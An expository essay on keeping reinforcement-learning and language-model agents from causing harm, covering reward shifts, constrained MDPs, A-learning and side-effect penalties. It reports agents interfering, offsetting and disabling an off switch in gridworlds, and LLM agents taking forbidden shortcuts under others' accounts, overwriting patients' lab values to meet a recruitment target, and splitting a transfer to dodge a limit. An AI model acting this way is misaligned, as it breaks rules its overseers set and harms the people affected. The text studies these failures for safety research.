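Reinforcement learning usually describes a task as a Markov decision process. This consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to another, and a reward for each step. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less. If r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards, a policy (a rule for choosing actions) has the value

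V = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

where E stands for the expected value. Now add a constant m to every reward. If the task never ends, the value of every policy rises by

m + γm + γ²m + … = m / (1 − γ)

This amount is the same for all policies, so it doesn't change their ranking. With γ = 0.9, an agent that gets hurt on every step has a value of −10, and one that never gets hurt has a value of 0. Adding 2 to every reward changes these values to 10 and 20 (own calculation). Getting hurt now earns a reward of +1, but the agent avoids it just as before, because a step without getting hurt earns +2.

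Desire-values in NAL, by contrast, have a fixed midpoint at an expectation of 0.5. If a designer raised every expectation by 0.2, an agent with a threshold of 0.5 would start performing actions it knows nothing about (own argument). Positive and negative therefore have a meaning in NAL that they lack in this kind of reward task.

### Seeking the hazard

The sign of the reward matters when the agent can end the task. Suppose each step gives a reward of −1 and the exit is 10 steps away. A hazard is one step away, and entering it gives an additional −5 and ends the episode. Without discounting, walking to the exit totals −10 and entering the hazard totals −6, so the agent heads for the hazard.

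Adding a constant to the reward for each step now changes the ranking, because longer episodes collect the constant more often (own calculation):

| Added to each step | Walk to the exit | Enter the hazard | Wander for 100 steps | Best of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −10 | −6 | −100 | hazard |
| 0.5 | −5 | −5.5 | −50 | exit |
| 1 | 0 | −5 | 0 | exit or wandering |
| 2 | 10 | −4 | 100 | wandering |

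After an episode ends, the agent receives a reward of 0 on every later step, so continuing at 0 per step is as good as stopping. If each step has a negative reward, the agent has a reason to end the episode, and the hazard is one way to do that. In a discounted task, the designer could restore the original ranking by also adding the constant on every step after the end (own argument).

A larger penalty would keep the agent out of the hazard, but the size needed depends on the rest of the task. Here it must exceed 9. If the exit were 100 steps away, it would have to exceed 99 (own calculation).

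The agent seeks the event that the designer penalized, much as the agent in the paradox does what hurts it. But entering the hazard is the best policy for the rewards in the first row, whereas pressing the button did nothing to achieve the goal ¬hurt!. The designer chose the wrong reward values, and a better learner would only find the hazard sooner (own argument).

Anti-goals would not get the agent to the exit either. Entering the hazard prevents further step penalties, so Xu's rules give the agent both a reason to enter it and a reason not to. If the agent is equally averse to the hazard and to further penalties, the two reasons nearly cancel, and it stays where it is and keeps incurring step penalties (own calculation).

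### A separate limit on harm

A constrained Markov decision process keeps harm out of the reward. Each step has a reward r and a separate cost c, and the agent maximizes one subject to a limit d on the other:

maximize E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …] subject to E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …] ≤ d

In the hazard example, let entering the hazard have a cost of 1 and everything else a cost of 0. If d is 0, the agent has to walk to the exit however far away it is, so the designer no longer needs to know the distance.

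Many algorithms for these problems still use a penalty internally, but they adjust its size themselves, raising it when the expected cost is above the limit and lowering it when the cost is below. With the original rewards, an additional penalty of 4 makes the hazard exactly as bad as the 10-step walk. If the exit were 100 steps away, the additional penalty would have to be 94 (own calculation).

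If the limit d is above zero, the agent still seeks the hazard as often as d allows. When d is 0.1, the best policy without discounting is to enter the hazard in one episode out of ten and walk to the exit in the other nine. Its average return is −9.6, compared with −10 for always walking (own calculation).

The limit also applies to an average over many episodes, so a single episode can exceed it. If no policy can meet the limit, the problem has no solution, just as no plan can satisfy a constraint that a burning kitchen already violates.

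### Keeping only the safe actions

An agent can instead learn which actions to rule out when harm must stop altogether. *On Avoidance Learning with Partial Observability* (Ameloot, 2016) proposes A-learning, an algorithm that uses no rewards. The agent receives only aversive signals, which are either present or absent.

Ameloot motivates it with a task that has two actions. Action a always brings +1. Action b brings +5 for a long stretch, then −10 for an equally long stretch, and keeps alternating. He simulated Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps a running estimate of each action's value, with each stretch lasting 800 uses of b. Each result moved the estimate a quarter of the way towards the latest evidence, so the estimate for b rose and fell with the stretches and never settled.

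However, his simulation alternated the two actions regardless of the estimates. An agent that always took the action with the higher estimate would switch to action a after a few bad results and stop trying b. It would have problems only if it kept exploring, because it could then try b during a run of good results and return to it (own argument). Steadily shrinking the learning steps would make the estimates converge, but Ameloot objects that the agent then learns ever more slowly, and that nobody knows how good its estimates are at any given time.

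A-learning works with pairs of a feature and an action. A feature is something the agent can observe, such as "the light is on". The algorithm has three steps:

1. At the start, it allows every action for every feature.
2. In each state, the agent takes any action that at least one of the present features allows.
3. If an aversive signal follows, or if the agent reaches a state with no allowed actions, the algorithm removes that action for all the features that were present. The task then restarts.

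The agent never restores a removed pair, so the set of allowed pairs eventually stops changing. Ameloot proves that if some set of pairs reliably avoids aversive signals and dead ends, learning never removes any of those pairs. Ameloot also proves that once the removals have stopped, every run from a start state that still has an allowed action is free of aversive signals.

In the light-and-button example, A-learning correctly stops the agent from pressing when the light is on. The first hurt removes pressing as an option for both "the light is on" and "the button is in view". This eliminates the general association that misled the NARS, however many harmless presses came before. In the dark, "the light is off" still allows pressing, so the agent sometimes presses and sometimes waits, and neither causes harm (own calculation).

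The method also covers harms that the agent must act to prevent. If waiting under the light leads to hurt, the agent can no longer choose to wait there, so it presses, which is the only option left. After the pan handle burns it once, it turns the handle every evening (own argument). Rare harms are therefore no obstacle for this method, although they are for Xu's system.

A drawback of A-learning is that it treats all harms as equally bad. If pressing hurts and waiting causes a fire, the agent removes both and has no allowed action left, although it may learn to stay out of the room. In a world where every action occasionally goes wrong, it would eventually have no allowed actions at all. One faulty signal permanently rules out an action (own argument). A-learning also needs someone to restart the task. Ameloot gives the example of a robot that falls into a pit and cannot reliably get out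 without a supervisor.

### Penalties for side effects

Limits and aversive signals both require the designer to know what the agent should avoid. A robot crossing a room could break a vase, spill coffee or do countless other things that nobody thought to list. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, therefore studied a general penalty for changing the world. Their agent receives

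r − β · d(s; s′)

where r is the reward for the task, s is the resulting state, s′ is a baseline state for comparison, d measures how far s departs from s′, and β sets the weight of the penalty. A suitable β stops the agent from breaking a vase to save a few steps but still lets it break eggs for an omelette. A constraint that rules out every irreversible change would also rule out the omelette.

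Their main measure, relative reachability, counts lost options. R(x; y) measures how easily the agent can get from state x to state y, from 0 for impossible to 1. The penalty averages the losses over all states z:

d(s; s′) = average of max(R(s′; z) − R(s; z), 0)

If half of all possible states contain an intact vase, breaking the only vase makes that half unreachable. If the agent could otherwise reach every state, and delays don't count, the penalty is 0.5 (own calculation).

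The choice of baseline matters just as much. If s′ is the starting state, the penalty also covers changes the agent didn't cause. Krakovna and colleagues tested this in a small gridworld where a conveyor belt carries a sushi dish to a person, who eats it at the end of the belt. Eating the sushi is irreversible, so the agent can avoid a penalty by taking it off the belt on the way to its own destination. They call this behavior interference.

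An alternative baseline is the world as it would have been if the agent had done nothing from the start. In a second gridworld, a vase is about to fall off the belt, and the agent earns a reward of 50 for rescuing it. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so an intact vase counts as a departure from the baseline. The agent therefore collects its reward and then puts the vase back on the belt to break, which is called offsetting.

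A third baseline, stepwise inaction, avoids both problems. It compares the result of each action with the result of doing nothing *on that step*. After the rescue, doing nothing leaves the vase safe, so the agent gains nothing by putting it back. A vase on the belt breaks only later, so the penalty must also compare how the two states would develop if the agent did nothing from then on.

Krakovna and colleagues trained a Q-learning agent for 10,000 episodes, tuned β separately for each penalty and averaged the results over 20 runs. The table shows the results for relative reachability with discounting, on a scale where 1 is the desired behavior and 0 the undesired behavior:

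| Baseline | Sushi | Vase |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.8 | 0.98 |
| Starting state | 0 (interference) | good |
| Inaction from the start | near 1 | 0 (offsetting) |
| Stepwise inaction | near 1 | good |

In both tasks, an agent with no penalty did far better than one with the wrong penalty. Tuning β can't fix offsetting, because with a small β the agent still gains by putting the vase back, and with a very large β it never rescues the vase (own argument).

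Both failures resemble the negated goal. The agent treats "no difference from the baseline" as something to bring about, so anything that reduces the difference becomes a means, whether or not the agent caused the difference. Like ΔP in the button example, the stepwise baseline helps because it compares taking each action with not taking it in the present circumstances (own argument).

Doing nothing is not always a safe standard, though. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a car on a winding road, where doing nothing at any moment leads to a crash. An agent driving the car would get no penalty for spilling coffee, since the crash would have spilled it anyway.

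Removing one bad incentive can also expose another. With a version of relative reachability that ignored delays, the agent did not offset, even under the ordinary inaction baseline, because lifting the vase is reversible and so incurred no penalty. In a further test, an agent using the same version disabled its off switch.

These experiments are proofs of concept from 2018. They needed a perfect simulator to determine what would have happened if the agent had done nothing, and the exact measure compares all pairs of states, which is impractical outside small grids. A later variant, attainable utility preservation, penalizes changes in how well the agent could pursue a set of other rewards. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts this penalty to language-model agents. It adjusts the penalty's weight during use because the original method offered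 no principled way to choose the weight and no guarantee about how often harm would occur.

### Telling a language-model agent what not to do

A language model agent generates text and can use tools, such as a command line. Its designer can write a prohibition in plain words. When the agent breaks the prohibition, the likely explanation is either that doing so helped with its task, which would be means-end reasoning, or that mentioning the forbidden thing in the prompt made it more likely.

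One way to separate them is to keep the prohibition and change only how useful the forbidden action is. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) did this with ten models and seven computing tasks. Each task had an official procedure and a shortcut, such as submitting a job under somebody else's account. When the shortcut was forbidden, blocking the official procedure added 15.7 percentage points to the share of runs in which the agent took the shortcut, or about 33 more runs out of 210 (own calculation). The prohibition applied whether or not the official procedure was blocked, so its mention of the shortcut cannot easily explain the increase (own argument).

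Such violations were uncommon. The agents took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, including runs that permitted it, and two Gemini models accounted for about two-thirds of the cases. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues caution that their measure records what an agent did, not why.

Violations were more frequent when agents had a performance target to meet. Li, Fung and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*, tested 12 models in 40 scenarios. A panel of other models judged that the agents had deliberately broken rules in 0% (Claude Opus 4.7) to 62.8% (Grok 4.20) of runs. In one scenario, an agent had to invite 50 eligible patients to a clinical trial, and its instructions required it to recruit only patients who genuinely met the criteria. It found only 30 and overwrote the laboratory values of 25 others so that they would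 qualify. The part of the instructions that Li and colleagues print does not mention editing laboratory values, so the agent probably did not get the idea from the prohibition (own argument).

*The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent working around a rule. The model refused to transfer $2,000 when it had no tools, because the limit was $1,000 per transaction, but once it had tools it made two transfers of $1,000.

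The evidence for the other explanation comes mostly from what models write. *Don't Think of the White Bear* (2025) reports that models became more likely to produce a word after an instruction not to mention it. Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, found a more limited effect in one 7-billion-parameter model. Naming the forbidden word raised its probability in 27% of the cases where the model used it and 13% of the cases where it didn't. In most failures, the instruction lowered the word's probability, but not enough to prevent its use.

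Mentioning an action can also make it more likely, at least in small models. In *Feedback That Backfires*, Gumaan (2026) tested six models with at most 1.7 billion parameters on simulated tool calls and program repair. When a tool call failed, its text normally stayed in the conversation along with the error message. The probability of choosing that call from four candidate actions rose from 0.06 before the attempt to 0.54 after it. The call's text accounted for 83% of the effect, and telling the models not to repeat the call didn't help.

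A model may also stop following a prohibition as a conversation gets longer. In *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, Gamage (2026) gave models formatting rules and then continued the conversation. Between the 5th and 16th turns, Mistral Large 3's compliance with a ban on bullet points fell from 73% to 33%, but it kept including a required incident number every time. One of the four models with detailed data, Gemma 4 31B, showed almost no decline. These were rules about text, so the result may not apply to actions.

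For larger agents, the experiments on actions favor means-end reasoning as the explanation. The evidence that mentioning a forbidden action causes it so far comes only from very small models. None of these experiments reproduces the light-and-button paradox, in which the agent does the harmful thing in order to comply. The agents in the experiments break a rule to achieve something else (own argument).

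The two causes need different remedies. In Gumaan's small models, replacing the failed call with a description of the error removed 76% of the effect. Rewording would do little for an agent that can finish its task only by breaking the rule. That agent needs a legitimate way to stop, such as reporting that the task is impossible and having that report accepted as a result (own proposal).
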